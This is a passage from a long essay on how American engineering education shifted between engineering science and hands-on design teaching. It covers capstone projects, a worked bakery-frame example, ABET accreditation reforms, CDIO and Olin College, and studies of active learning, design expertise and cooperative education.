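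Ferguson's inventors show that some very good engineers thought in pictures, but they are weaker evidence about college teaching. Neither Evans nor Brindley learned to think this way in a college drawing class, and Brindley made no drawings, so his example gives little support for teaching people to draw. Drawing also survived in another form. Akera (2016), in *The Historical and Structural Context for the Proposed Changes to ABET Accreditation*, notes that its teachers reinvented the subject, first as descriptive geometry and then as computer-aided design. A student can discover on a screen that a spanner won't fit, but not how a tight bolt feels, so Ferguson's case is stronger for foundries and plant visits than for the drawing board.

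### What employers and professors complained of

By the 1990s large employers were making similar complaints. A National Research Council board gathered them for the National Academies' *Engineering Education* (1995). Paul Rubbert, chief of aerodynamics research at Boeing, told the board that undergraduate education was broken and colleges could not fix it mainly by tinkering. Robert Richie, who dealt with universities for Hewlett-Packard, called for "a complete reform and new mission".

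The industrial representatives who had asked the Grinter committee for scientifically trained engineers were judging a proposal, while Rubbert and Richie worked for companies that had been hiring such graduates for decades.

D. Allan Bromley, Yale's dean of engineering, gave the board a reason to care about the start of a project. He wrote that the first tenth of the decisions in an average project commit 80 to 90 per cent of the money and effort that follow. These early decisions involve economics, politics and ethics as well as technology, but engineering courses mostly prepared students for the later ones. The percentages are rough, but his point doesn't depend on them. If a town chooses a bridge when it needs a ferry, calculating the beams more accurately won't save much.

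In 2002 William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, and George Fisher, a former head of Kodak, blamed much of the weakness in engineering education on how universities reward professors. Their article "A Makeover for Engineering Education", in *Issues in Science and Technology*, defined engineering as "design under constraint". The constraints include nature, cost, safety, reliability and ease of maintenance, and nature is seldom the hardest. Universities judged engineering professors largely as they judged scientists, by their research, so many had never practised engineering and knew little about constraints other than nature. Wulf and Fisher asked readers to imagine a medical school that prohibited its teachers from practising medicine.

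Medical students spend much of their training in teaching hospitals among working doctors, and most engineering colleges have nothing similar. The comparison with medical schools is a little unfair in other respects, since no university forbids its engineers to consult, and medical schools also employ researchers who have never treated a patient.

Wulf and Fisher wanted colleges to teach new fundamentals, including biology, the mathematics behind digital computing and some knowledge of business, but not the details of particular industries. They agreed that the course was already too full, so they proposed that the four-year degree no longer be treated as a complete professional qualification. The colleges that had tried a five-year course after the war had soon gone back to four years.

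### Design in the last year and the first

Colleges found it easiest to add design at the start and end of the degree. At the end is the capstone course, in which a team of final-year students designs something for a real or realistic client. Capstone courses predate the reformers. In *The 2015 Capstone Design Survey Results* (Howe, Rosenbauer and Poulos, 2017), a third of departments said their courses were at least 25 years old, and one said its course was 126. But the courses had become longer, with more than half lasting two semesters in 2015, a much larger share than in the surveys of 1994 and 2005.

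A capstone course comes too late for students who have already left engineering. David Goldberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Illinois, complained in an interview for PE magazine's *Why Engineering Education Needs to Change* (2014) that a "math-science death march" drove out able students before they learned what engineering was. Charles Mann had made much the same complaint in 1918. From autumn 1991, Carnegie Mellon required all first-year engineering students to take two introductory courses taught by the engineering departments, alongside the usual mathematics and science.

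First-year students cannot calculate much, so their projects have to be small. A teacher might ask them to build a crane from cardboard and string to lift a kilogram. Most of the cranes will fold at the same place, where a long strip of cardboard is in compression. When the students study buckling in their mechanics course a year later, they will have seen it happen and may want to know how to predict it.

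### One project from brief to prototype

A capstone project shows most clearly what the reformers wanted students to practise. Suppose a bakery asks a college for a hoist. Its bakers lift 25-kilogram sacks of flour to empty them into a mixer whose rim is more than a metre high, and two bakers have hurt their backs. Four students take the job for a year.

The teacher starts work before the students do. She checks that the job is small enough for four people but hard enough to need some analysis, and gets the bakery's owner to accept that the machine may not work. She suspects that a hoist is the wrong answer but doesn't say so. She sends the students to the bakery for a morning to write down what the bakers do. They find that lifting the sack takes a second or two, and that the strain comes afterwards, when a baker has to hold it against the rim and twist while the flour runs out.

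The students rewrite the brief as a list of requirements. The machine must hold the sack while it empties, fit through an 80-centimetre door, and be easy to clean. The teacher keeps returning the list until the students can test every item, so "easy to clean" becomes "one person can clean it in five minutes".

They come back with a design for a powered hoist, and she refuses to discuss it until they have two alternatives. They add a ramp and a wheeled frame with a tray that a baker cranks up and tilts over the bowl. She asks what would make them give up each idea. The hoist needs a beam that the ceiling can't support, and the ramp needs more floor space than the bakery has, so they choose the frame.

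Now they need mechanics. The frame has a mass of 40 kilograms, centred 0.25 metres behind the front wheels. The sack hangs 0.30 metres in front of them. Multiplying each mass by its distance from the wheels gives the two turning effects:

- frame: 40 × 0.25 = 10
- sack: 25 × 0.30 = 7.5

The frame wins by a third, and the students report that it won't tip.

At the design review the teacher acts as a "sparring partner", a term from the British structural engineer Sir Alfred Pugsley. According to Invention & Technology, Pugsley proposed in the 1960s that the chief engineer of any pioneering project should have a senior colleague who saw nearly all the same information and whose objections he could not ignore. The teacher asks what the sack does when the tray tilts. It slides, and if it slides 15 centimetres before the flour starts to run, its turning effect is 25 × 0.45 = 11.25, and the machine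 falls into the mixer.

The students' arithmetic is correct, but they calculated for the sack in its original position. They move the front wheels 10 centimetres forward, which changes the figures to 14 for the frame and 8.75 for the sack. Then they have to go back to the bakery to check whether the longer legs fit under the mixer.

The students build the frame, and the teacher inspects it before anyone uses it. She insists that they first test it with a sandbag and with nobody standing in front. It stays up, but with real flour it jams on the second day because damp flour has set hard in the rails that guide the tray. She had thought this might happen and let it, since they would lose an afternoon and nobody would be hurt. She would never have let them find out that way that the frame could tip. The students replace the rails with hinged arms, which changes the weight of the frame, so they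 repeat the tipping calculation before the bakers try it.

Finally, the teacher has to give individual marks to four students who worked on one machine. In a 2015 survey by Howe and colleagues, 90 per cent of the teachers who answered the question on marking gave individual marks that took account of both the team's work and the student's own. Most also used students' opinions of one another, at least to a small extent.

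Teaching of this kind takes a lot of time. The University of Georgia's *2025 Capstone Design Program Highlights* (2025) lists more than 450 students in 113 teams. Meeting each team for an hour a week would occupy nearly three full-time teachers, not counting the time needed to find clients, read reports and inspect frames.

### Spreading the change

The National Science Foundation tried to spread such teaching through grants. In 1988 it funded ten experiments in undergraduate engineering courses. One was at Drexel University in Philadelphia, where engineers and teachers of other subjects taught the first two years together, with much of the work in the laboratory. From 1990 the foundation made larger grants to groups of colleges, called Engineering Education Coalitions, to develop new courses together and pass them on. By late 1994, according to the National Academies, eight coalitions had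 58 members. Drexel's programme became the model for one of them, the Gateway coalition, whose members reported that more first-year students stayed.

The coalitions had money but no power over other colleges, and even their own professors often divided the grant into the usual separate projects. The National Academy of Engineering concluded in 2005 that a decade or so of scattered efforts had brought isolated successes but had not changed the system as a whole.

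Accreditation reached every college, and by the 1990s many engineering professors were complaining that ABET's evaluators did little but count hours. ABET responded by adopting Engineering Criteria 2000 in 1997. The criteria listed eleven things that graduates should be able to do, known as "a to k", including designing something to meet a need within realistic limits, working in a team from several fields, and communicating well. Each department had to set its own aims, collect evidence of what its students could do, and use it to improve its courses. For example, a department might ask visiting engineers to mark capstone reports, find that most teams had ignored cost, add a costing exercise to a second-year course, and show the evaluator the next year's reports.

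Wulf and Fisher thought the change in accreditation criteria was a huge step. They summed up its message to colleges as "You can do that; just do it well!" But Akera wrote that for many colleges the eleven outcomes simply became another list of requirements. A department worried about its accreditation would find it safer to document all eleven than to try something unusual.

ABET also still required a year of mathematics and basic science and a year and a half of engineering subjects, the latter equal to the old minimums for engineering science and for analysis and design combined. Departments now had to provide a major design project near the end of the degree, but otherwise they could fill the engineering time with as much theory as they liked. Colleges had more freedom to change, but those that did not want to faced little pressure beyond the paperwork.

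### CDIO and Olin College

Around 2000 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three Swedish universities worked out a fuller plan called CDIO, for conceive, design, implement and operate, the four stages in the life of a product. They wanted students to go through a whole cycle of designing and building at least twice, first at a basic level and then at an advanced one. The science courses remain between these projects, but their teachers are also responsible for skills such as teamwork and writing. A fluid mechanics teacher might have teams measure the drag on a model car and defend their results to the class, and grade them on both the measurements and the defense.

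College projects most easily leave out the fourth stage, operation. The students on the bakery project would experience it if they had to write the cleaning instructions and come back six months later to see whether anyone followed them. Well over a hundred institutions around the world have since joined the scheme, but membership means only that a college has accepted the plan, and some departments surely follow it more closely than others.

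Olin College, near Boston, was a more radical experiment. A private foundation created it in the late 1990s to teach engineering in a new way, and its first full class arrived in 2002. It has no academic departments and does not offer tenure. Students design and build things from their first year, and in their final year they work in teams for outside clients. Goldberg, whose university worked with Olin, said teachers at both places asked students why they had chosen engineering and built on the answers.

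According to Akera, reforms come every 15 to 20 years but tenured professors stay longer, so every department in an established college contains people committed to different reforms. A new college like Olin avoids this difficulty. But Olin is tiny, chooses its students carefully and started with a very large gift. A state university with several thousand engineering students could copy its first-year projects much more easily than its staffing.

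### The reply from the defenders of theory

People who prefer a degree built on theory have three main answers, and the first is about time. Every hour the bakery's students spent on rails and flour was an hour they could not spend on thermodynamics, which they may need in many different jobs. Akera, who describes the dispute without taking this side, says the four-year degree has accumulated so many layers of subject matter that colleges have little room to change it.

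They also think that principles should come first. The bakery's students could check the frame only because someone had taught them how turning effects balance. Otherwise they would have had to build it to find out that it fell. A project also teaches only the theory it needs, so a student who has spent a year on flour sacks may never study heat transfer. Gaetano Lanza likewise put the fundamental subjects before everything else in 1893.

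The third answer is that firms can teach practice. Since the 1920s many professors, particularly at leading universities, have held that a first degree should lay the foundations for practice and leave the rest until later. Akera finds that large employers have generally agreed, because they want recruits they can train for their own purposes. The National Academy of Engineering wanted change, but it also credited engineering science with producing graduates who developed better products, and developed them faster, than earlier methods had allowed.

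Lack of time is a good argument against adding more projects, but a weaker one against changing what students do in the hours they already have. A mechanics teacher could hand out the drawing of the bakery's frame without showing the position of the sack, and ask what might make the machine tip. The students would use the same principle, but they would also have to notice that the sack's position matters. The exercise would take no more class time, though it would take longer to grade.

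Whether a degree suits employers depends on which employers a college has in mind. Akera points out that small and medium-sized firms have different needs, and the people from Boeing and Hewlett-Packard who said the existing degree did not suit them either were speaking for large companies. The National Research Council's board thought no single course could prepare students for immediate practice, research and other professions. As one possibility, it suggested three routes to the degree, a more elaborate version of the division that colleges had made the Grinter committee drop.

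### Project courses in 2025 and 2026

Design has returned to nearly every American engineering degree, in a limited way. ABET replaced the eleven outcomes in its criteria with seven, after a review that began in 2009 and drew 75 suggestions for additions. The present criteria require 30 semester hours of mathematics and basic science, 45 of engineering subjects, and a final design project that uses engineering standards and satisfies several constraints. One of the seven outcomes mentions engineering judgement, but only in connection with experiments.

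In 2015 all but two of 522 respondents to the capstone survey had such a course. Surveys of capstone teachers are bound to find capstones, so the accreditation rule is better evidence of how common they are. The surveys are more useful for showing what the courses are like. In chemical engineering, *How We Teach* (Ford, Cole and colleagues, 2022) found that 68 per cent of the 58 institutions that replied gave the capstone two or three courses, with an average of 5.4 credit hours, or about 4 per cent of a typical degree. Only a fifth had the design courses throughout the degree that reformers had asked for.

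Most professors still do not teach these courses. In 2015 the majority of programmes gave teaching credit for the capstone to a fifth of their staff or fewer. In *The 2025 Capstone Survey* (Howe, Webster and Turner, 2026), 69 of the 321 capstone teachers who described the strengths of their approach mentioned experience in industry. Teachers most often named time and workload as their biggest challenges, followed closely by the difficulty of keeping students committed. Wulf and Fisher's complaint about rewards still applies. Nine in ten respondents in 2015 said that their universities counted the capstone as ordinary teaching for promotion, so a professor who takes on the extra work may get no extra credit for it.

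Generative AI has made some of this work easier for students and harder for teachers to judge. A team can now ask a chatbot for a list of requirements, a dozen concepts, a tipping calculation, the control software and a draft of the final report. In 2015 the final report was among the items that counted most towards the mark, but a teacher can now learn much less from a polished report about who understood the design. She can learn more from questions at a review, early sketches and the record of what went wrong in testing. Capstone teachers were already moving in that direction, and in 2025 they put more emphasis on the design process, relative to the finished product, than they had ten years earlier.

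Ferguson worried that an engineer who uses commercial software cannot easily find out what its author assumed. The assumptions behind a chatbot's answer are even harder to trace. In Invention & Technology, Ferguson repeats a Canadian engineer's call for designers who can "stand up to and reject or modify the results" of a computer analysis.

A good chatbot might well have listed the sliding sack as a hazard for the bakery's students, but probably along with many others, and the students would have had to decide which ones mattered in that room. Its answer could not have included how much space there was under the mixer, or that the bakers hurt themselves while pouring, unless somebody had gone to look.

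## What studies show about project and design teaching

Between 1994 and 2001, ten engineering education journals and two annual conferences published 273 papers with "design" in the title. Turns, Cardella and colleagues (2006) reviewed them in *Tackling the Research-to-Teaching Challenge in Engineering Design Education*, partly to see how the professors who wrote them had judged their own courses. About 35 per cent of the papers had data to support their conclusions about student learning, and 36 per cent contained general conclusions without any. In three quarters of the papers, the professors relied at least partly on their own observations. A professor who has spent a year setting up a design course is badly placed to judge it, and seldom has a class taught the old way to compare it with.

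Nobody seems to have followed graduates of project-based and conventional degrees into their careers and compared their work. Researchers have instead used data that are easier to collect, such as exam marks, graduates' opinions of their own skills, and how people behave when given a few hours to work on a design problem.

### Graduates before and after Engineering Criteria 2000

In 2002 ABET commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether Engineering Criteria 2000, which based accreditation on what graduates could do, had made any difference. *Engineering Change* (Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein, 2006) compared the class of 1994, who had studied under the old rules, with the class of 2004. The survey covered seven branches of engineering at 40 colleges, and about 5,500 of the earlier graduates (42 per cent) and 4,300 of the later ones (34 per cent) replied.

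The graduates rated their own abilities at the time they left college, from 1 (no ability) to 5 (high ability). The researchers adjusted the averages for differences in the students' backgrounds and in the colleges they attended. The class of 2004 rated itself higher on all nine scales, including these seven:

| Ability | Class of 1994 | Class of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 |
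| Applying engineering skills and tools | 3.56 | 3.95 |
| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 |
| Communication | 3.74 | 3.97 |
| Design and problem-solving | 3.67 | 3.89 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 |

The researchers also expressed the gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. A gain of 0.2 moves a typical graduate from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The gains averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.07 for mathematics and science to 0.80 for societal and global issues. The graduates' answers showed no sign that time spent on teamwork and communication had weakened the teaching of theory, as some professors had feared.

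How much of the gain came from the new criteria is less clear. Between half and two thirds of the professors said they had made more use of methods such as group work, design projects and case studies in a course they taught regularly. But 82 per cent took personal credit for the changes in their courses, and only 28 per cent thought ABET had had a moderate or strong influence. Heads of programmes gave ABET much more credit. The class of 2004 had also spent only part of its time under the new rules, which became compulsory in 2001, when most of these students had already started (Peterson, 2024, *A longitudinal study of the ABET outcomes based accreditation model*).

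Other things changed in those ten years too. The class of 2004 had grown up with personal computers, which alone could explain some of its greater confidence with engineering tools. A better test would compare colleges that adopted the criteria early with those that adopted them late. The researchers had picked programmes with different review dates, so their sample allowed this comparison.

### What self-reports can and cannot show

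The researchers collected all their data in the academic year 2003–04, so the 1994 graduates had to rate from memory how able they had been a decade earlier. Ten years of work may have shown them gaps in their education that new graduates had not yet noticed, leading them to rate their younger selves lower. The class of 2004 could then come out ahead even if the two classes had been equally good. People can also remember themselves as more able than they were, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from the answers which effect was stronger.

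Lattuca and her colleagues defended self-reports by citing earlier research in which self-ratings correlated with test scores at about 0.5 to 0.7. They argued that such ratings are good enough for comparing groups. The correlations show that students who rate themselves highly tend to score well, but not that two classes ten years apart mean the same thing by a 4. If one class rated itself more generously than the other, ratings could still track scores within each class, but comparing the two classes' ratings would be misleading.

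The researchers had planned to make such a check by comparing results from 1996 and 2004 on the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, which graduates take on the way to becoming licensed engineers, but they could not get permission to use the scores.

The 1,622 employers surveyed partly disagreed with the graduates. They had seen modest improvements in teamwork and communication over the previous seven to ten years, and no change in mathematics, science and technical skills. They thought problem-solving had declined slightly, although eight in ten still rated it at least adequate. Barely half rated new engineers adequate at understanding the organisational, cultural and environmental setting of their work. Employers thought this had got worse too, whereas graduates had reported their largest gain in a very similar area.

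Employers also relied on memory, and experienced people often think that standards are slipping. Large firms that recruited nationally were more favourable than small local ones. The safest conclusion is that new engineers got better at teamwork and communication, because both sides reported it. It is still unclear whether they got better at design, which the reformers cared about most.

### Active learning in ordinary classes

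Exam results give firmer evidence, though about a narrower question. Freeman, Eddy and colleagues (2014), in *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics*, combined 225 studies that compared ordinary lectures with classes in which students did something besides listen. These ranged from lectures where students spent 10 or 15 per cent of the time answering questions with handheld clickers to classes with no lecturing at all.

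In the 158 studies that reported scores on the same or equivalent tests, students in active classes scored an average of 0.47 standard deviations higher than students in lecture classes. That would move a student from the middle of a lecture class to the 68th percentile, or raise a typical grade from a B minus to a B. In the other 67 studies, 33.8 per cent of students failed or withdrew under lecturing and 21.8 per cent under active learning.

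Education studies often make weak comparisons, so the results of the better ones matter. In the 16 experiments that assigned students at random or had each group try both methods, the gain was 0.51 standard deviations. In the 51 that checked whether the groups had similar academic ability, it was 0.36. Gains were similar whether or not the same person taught both classes. However, the teachers had all volunteered to try the new methods, and Freeman and colleagues could not say whether professors who were forced to use them would do as well.

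The gain was larger on concept inventories, which are tests designed to catch common misunderstandings, than on teachers' own exams. A mechanics student may be able to calculate the stress in a beam and still believe that a beam carrying a load in the middle is most likely to break at its ends. An exam full of calculations can miss that mistake.

Freeman and colleagues studied only class sessions, not laboratories or homework, so their results don't test capstone projects. But the results do bear on the argument that colleges have no time for anything but theory. A professor can stop a lecture on beams and have students argue in pairs about which of two beams will break first, and this evidence suggests they will learn the theory better.

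Theobald and colleagues later found that active-learning classes also narrowed the gap in exam scores between students from underrepresented groups and their classmates, by about a third on average (*Active learning narrows achievement gaps for underrepresented students in undergraduate science, technology, engineering, and math*, 2020). The gap narrowed only in courses that spent much of their class time on active work, so a few clicker questions are probably not enough to reduce it.

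Researchers have tested full projects less thoroughly. Chen and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting the Effects of Project-Based Learning on Students' Academic Achievement*, combined 30 studies covering about 12,600 students in nine countries and found an average gain of 0.71 standard deviations over traditional teaching. This average covers schools as well as universities and many subjects besides engineering. It also measures achievement in the subject, so it is little evidence of whether the students could design anything.

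### How much guidance novices need

*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues that beginners learn badly when they are given a problem on the first day and left to solve it without guidance, though a college could read these results as a reason to teach that way.

Their argument starts from the limits of memory. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, but they can draw freely on what they already know. An experienced engineer who looks at the bakery's frame on wheels recognises a familiar problem of balance. A first-year student sees a tray, a sack, four wheels and some measurements, with nothing to connect them. Searching for a method takes up the attention he needs to notice the general principle, so he may get the frame to stand up and still learn very little about why it does.

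The best evidence for this comes from experiments with worked examples. Beginners who study solved problems usually do better on later tests than beginners who spend the same time solving the problems themselves. As students learn more, the advantage shrinks and can reverse, because a student who already knows the steps gains nothing from reading them. Kirschner and his colleagues therefore objected to open problems only for beginners, and they counted problem-based and experiential teaching among the methods that fail.

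Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*. They agreed that beginners need guidance but argued that good problem-based teaching provides it. Teachers ask leading questions, break a large task into smaller ones, and give a short lecture when a group needs one. They also thought tests of factual knowledge were too narrow a measure, since problem-based courses are meant to teach reasoning and independent learning as well.

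The bakery project fits their description, because the teacher questioned the students at every stage but left the design to them. The students had already learned the mechanics they needed. The criticism from Kirschner and his colleagues would be fair if a team had received its brief in September and not seen the teacher again until May.

The two sides differ less about whether to guide beginners than about when. Kirschner and his colleagues wanted teachers to explain the principle before students face the problem, while Hmelo-Silver and her colleagues were content for teachers to explain it when students need it. The results also depend on what researchers measure. Dochy and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Problem-Based Learning*, reviewed 43 studies, mostly of medical students. Students on problem-based courses were better at applying what they knew. They tended to know slightly less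 but remembered more of it later.

This evidence supports two different uses of projects in engineering colleges. By the final year, students know enough mechanics to gain from an open brief, provided that someone keeps questioning them. Most first-year students do not. Building a cardboard crane that collapses can make them curious about buckling, but they will probably learn the theory better from a clear explanation and a few solved examples. This makes the late capstone easier to defend than critics allowed and gives some support to Gaetano Lanza's view that fundamentals should come first, but it does not support teaching them by lectures alone.

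### How students and practising engineers tackle a design problem

Cynthia Atman and her colleagues spent years studying how people design. They recorded each person thinking aloud while working on an assigned problem, then sorted the recording into activities such as defining the problem, gathering information and comparing alternatives.

In *Engineering Student Design Processes* (2002), Cardella, Atman and colleagues gave students at the University of Pittsburgh two short problems. One was to design a launcher that would land a ping-pong ball on a target five metres away. The other was to find a cheap way to make a busy street outside the university bookshop safer to cross. They tested 32 first-year students and 61 seniors, 18 of whom had tried the same problems in their first year.

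The seniors produced better designs than the first-years on both problems. On the street crossing they also considered more alternatives, 2.5 on average against 1.4, but on the launcher they considered no more than the first-years did. The launcher resembled ordinary homework, and one student said he had solved something like it in class. The students knew the street, and many remembered details such as where the buildings stood. Even on the street crossing, the seniors spent an average of only 14 seconds comparing their options aloud.

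The 18 students whom the researchers tested twice made the biggest gains. That looks like strong evidence of learning, because each student's first attempt serves as a comparison. But the averages for all the seniors also make it possible to work out how the other 43, who had never seen the problems, must have done. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum:

| Problem | First-years (32) | Seniors new to the problems (43) | Seniors who had tried them before (18) |
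|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-pong launcher | 28 | 36 | 51 |
| Street crossing | 25 | 36 | 42 |

The 18 students tested in both years had done no better than their classmates as freshmen, so some of their later advantage probably came from having seen the problems before. The scores of the seniors who were new to the problems are a better guide to what three years of college had added. That gain was real but not large. The researchers had no comparison group of young people who had worked during those years, and they could not tell how much of the gain came from design courses, science courses, summer jobs or simply getting older. Some of it may also have come from weaker students leaving before their senior year.

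Atman, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering design processes*, compared 19 practising engineers with 26 first-year students and 24 seniors. The engineers, experts from several branches of engineering, had up to three hours to design a playground for a city block. The brief was vague, and participants had to ask for details such as the neighbourhood's population or the price of timber.

The experts took longer over every stage of the work. Atman and colleagues thought the most important differences lay in working out what the problem was and in gathering information, where the experts asked for more and covered a wider range of subjects. The experts' average times appear in Becker, Mentzer and colleagues (2012), *High School Student Engineering Design Thinking and Performance*, who gave the same task to 59 American high-school students:

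| Activity | Experts (minutes) | High-school students (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Gathering information | 23.0 | 9.9 |
| Generating ideas | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Working out the details | 73.2 | 54.4 |
| Checking whether the design would work | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Whole task | 131.9 | 91.7 |

The students usually took the first idea that came to them. The researchers thought no contractor could have built any of the playgrounds from the students' drawings. The experts differed in how long they spent gathering information. The standard deviation was 16 minutes, so some of them must have spent very little time on it.

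About half the high-school students were finishing a sequence of engineering courses and the others were just starting one. This comparison is the closest these studies come to testing design teaching, and the results were mixed. When the figures for boys and girls are averaged, the students who had taken the courses spent about five minutes checking whether their designs would work, compared with three and a half for the beginners. But they spent only about eight minutes gathering information, compared with about twelve for the beginners, who were closer to the experts. None of the students finishing the sequence drew up a table to compare alternatives, though all of them had taken a final design course. The groups were small and individual times varied enormously, so these differences may be due to chance.

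Time is also only a rough sign of skill. Students don't become experts by reading about playgrounds for longer, and they could easily be taught to divide their time as experts do without learning the judgement behind it. The 19 engineers were not playground specialists either. *Design considerations* (Krause, Atman and colleagues, 2012) compared four playground specialists with five engineers on the same task. The specialists considered the social setting and how people would use the place, and relied mainly on their professional knowledge. With nine people the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of an expert's judgement is specific to one kind of work. A college can teach students to ask questions before they draw anything, but it can't give them years of experience in that work.

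In these experiments each person worked alone on something that nobody was going to build, so an engineer who is good at persuading a contractor or calming a client would have had no chance to show that skill. Trevelyan (2010) complains that writers on engineering education nearly always treat engineering work as solitary problem-solving.

### Grades, pay and cooperative education

Students on cooperative courses, who alternate study with paid jobs, deal with contractors and clients. Supporters of these courses claim that the students learn more, find work more easily and earn more, and several studies have found differences of this kind. Blair, Millea and Hammer (2004) reported in *The Impact of Cooperative Education on Academic Performance and Compensation of Engineering Majors* that engineering students at Mississippi State University who completed three terms of work had higher grades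 and higher starting salaries than other students, and took longer to graduate. Cooperative students at Georgia Tech took about six months longer to finish but saved on tuition because they enrolled for fewer terms, according to Thomas Akins's paper for the National Academy of Engineering.

Students choose to join these courses, and employers choose among those who apply, so a difference in pay may not be an effect of the courses. Suppose a college has 100 strong students, who will start on $80,000 whatever they do, and 100 average ones, who will start on $70,000. If 70 of the strong students and 30 of the average ones take cooperative jobs, the cooperative group will average $77,000 and the others $73,000. The jobs will seem to add $4,000 a year even though they had no effect. Herman Schneider had the same difficulty with his Lehigh graduates a century earlier.

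Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing students who had the same grades before their first job. Some bias will remain, because employers also notice confidence and common sense in interviews, and these do not appear in a transcript.

In their survey for ABET, Lattuca and her colleagues adjusted for students' backgrounds and found that internships and cooperative jobs, design competitions and membership of a student engineering society were each linked to higher ratings on at least six of the nine abilities. These links were weaker than those with classroom experiences, especially clear teaching, feedback from teachers and working with other students. However, the graduates rated themselves, and students who entered design competitions were probably keener than average to begin with.

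The evidence that cooperative education improves pay and job prospects is stronger than the evidence that it improves skill. An employer who has watched a student work for a year knows more about him than his grades show, and may offer him a higher salary for that reason even if he learned nothing that year.

### A test of judgement ten years on

Nobody has measured engineering judgement, which practising engineers told Mann they valued more than technique. Exams taken at 20 do not measure it, and questionnaires will not either, because graduates who lack judgement are unlikely to know it.

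A direct test of project teaching would be expensive but not complicated. Several colleges would offer a degree with projects every year alongside their ordinary one, with the same entry requirements and core science courses. They would assign the project places by lottery among applicants, so that the keener students did not all end up in one group. Five and ten years after graduation, researchers would give both groups the same drawings, calculations and client letters, with several planted mistakes, including a load in the wrong place, a misplaced decimal point and a client request for the wrong thing. The graduates would say what they would query and what they would want to find out before going further. Experienced engineers would mark the answers without knowing who had taken which degree.

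To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people in each group. If half the graduates can't be found or refuse to take part after ten years, each group must start with 800. Four colleges could supply that many if each enrolled 200 students in each kind of degree over four years. The tests would have to be different each time, because the Pittsburgh students seem to have done better on problems they had seen before.

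The main obstacle is time. This experiment would take about 14 years from the first students' arrival to their last test, and longer to finish testing those who enrolled later, while the Pennsylvania State researchers had three and a half years for their work. A quicker but weaker version could start now with colleges that added a lot of project work at a known date. Researchers could give the same bundle to people who graduated in the few years before and after the change, who would by now have nearly equal experience, and compare them with graduates of similar colleges that made no such change.

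## What each kind of training passed on and what it lost

Until somebody runs a test like that, comparisons of the four ways of training engineers must rely on material of very uneven quality. In the table, E marks entries based on evidence such as counts, records or measurements, T marks testimony from engineers, employers or students, and I marks inferences from how students spent their time.

| | Learning on the job | Schools with workshops | Engineering science | Restored design |
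|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel for materials and manufacture | Strong in one trade (T) | Moderate, fading by the 1930s (T) | Weak (T) | Some, from one or two projects (I) |
| Sense of cost and client | Strong in small firms (T) | Weak, except in commercial shops and cooperative courses (T) | Weak (T) | Moderate at best (T) |
| Handling unfamiliar problems | Weak without private reading (T) | Unknown | Strong if the theory applies (I), weak if the problem is vague (T) | Disputed: graduates saw a gain, employers did not (T) |
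| Detecting a wrong calculation | Good on familiar work only (T) | Unknown | Weak (T) | Unknown |
| Carrying methods between fields | Weak (T) | Moderate (I) | Strong for the method (E), unproven for the average graduate | Depends on the science courses kept (I) |
| Lasting usefulness | Habits last, methods date (T) | Much the same, with some theory (I) | Principles last, but students forget them (T) | Unknown |
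| Numbers trained | Few per master (I) | About 4,300 graduates a year by 1915 (E) | Large lecture classes (I) | Nearly every student, in small doses (E) |
| Who got in | Often men with money or connections; field work more open (T) | Ordinary students, but 60 per cent did not finish (E) | Those good at mathematics (T) | Much the same applicants; some colleges kept more of them (T) |

The most reliable entries are mostly near the bottom of the table, because colleges count their students. Nearly all the evidence about skill comes from people with a stake in the matter, such as shop owners who distrusted diplomas. These people are more credible when they criticise their own side, as John Jervis did when he complained about field-trained engineers. His complaint is the main reason for the low ratings in the first column.

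Jervis also made a mistake of the kind he complained about. According to *Engineering Success and Disaster* (Aldrich, 1999), a history of American railway bridges, he served on a committee that gave an award to an iron bridge called Rider's Patent. In about 1847 Squire Whipple, who had published a way to calculate the force in each part of a bridge, pointed out that some of Rider's iron would be stressed to 26,000 pounds per square inch, when accepted practice allowed 10,000 to 15,000. Three years later one of the bridges gave way on the Erie Railroad. Jervis, who was among the best engineers to learn on the job, apparently missed what Whipple had found by arithmetic.

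Students at schools with workshops saw more kinds of work than most apprentices, though only briefly. Seely mentions students who rode a steam locomotive to measure its efficiency, and says that even electrical engineers learned to survey. Admission standards also varied greatly, even among the land-grant colleges. Cornell had the highest of any American engineering school, which made it easier for Robert Thurston to teach principles there. Admitting only strong mathematicians can also make a course look better than it is, because some graduates who do well on unfamiliar calculations could have done so when they arrived.

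### Can a college teach an intuitive sense?

The Grinter committee remarked that many engineers succeed through an intuitive sense that nobody can organise into teachable knowledge. Such an engineer may feel that a retaining wall in a drawing is too thin before he can say why.

The remark is true, and it gives colleges a reason to leave such skill to employers. A professor can show a student where his calculation went wrong, but it is hard to do that with a hunch, and harder still to mark one fairly. Many professors have never practised engineering, so they have few good hunches to pass on. An engineer's hunches from working on one kind of wall may also mislead him about another.

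But the conclusion follows only if colleges should teach nothing except organised knowledge, and the committee wanted students to learn design from cases. A college that could find practitioners could also put students to work beside them, as the pump works did with Frederick Taylor. Robinson and Faulkner argue that the committee set out principles of education rather than a single curriculum, which would leave a college free to try this.

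Two well-known collapses, about a century apart, are test cases for how far an engineer can trust a feel for structures without theory, or theory without that feel.

### The Ashtabula bridge

On the night of 29 December 1876, an iron railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under the Pacific Express in a snowstorm. The carriages fell about 65 feet and caught fire, and the state legislature's committee put the dead at between 80 and 100. The railway's president, Amasa Stone, had planned the bridge himself. Griggs writes in *Ashtabula Bridge Failure* that Stone had built many successful wooden bridges on a pattern patented by his brother-in-law, William Howe.

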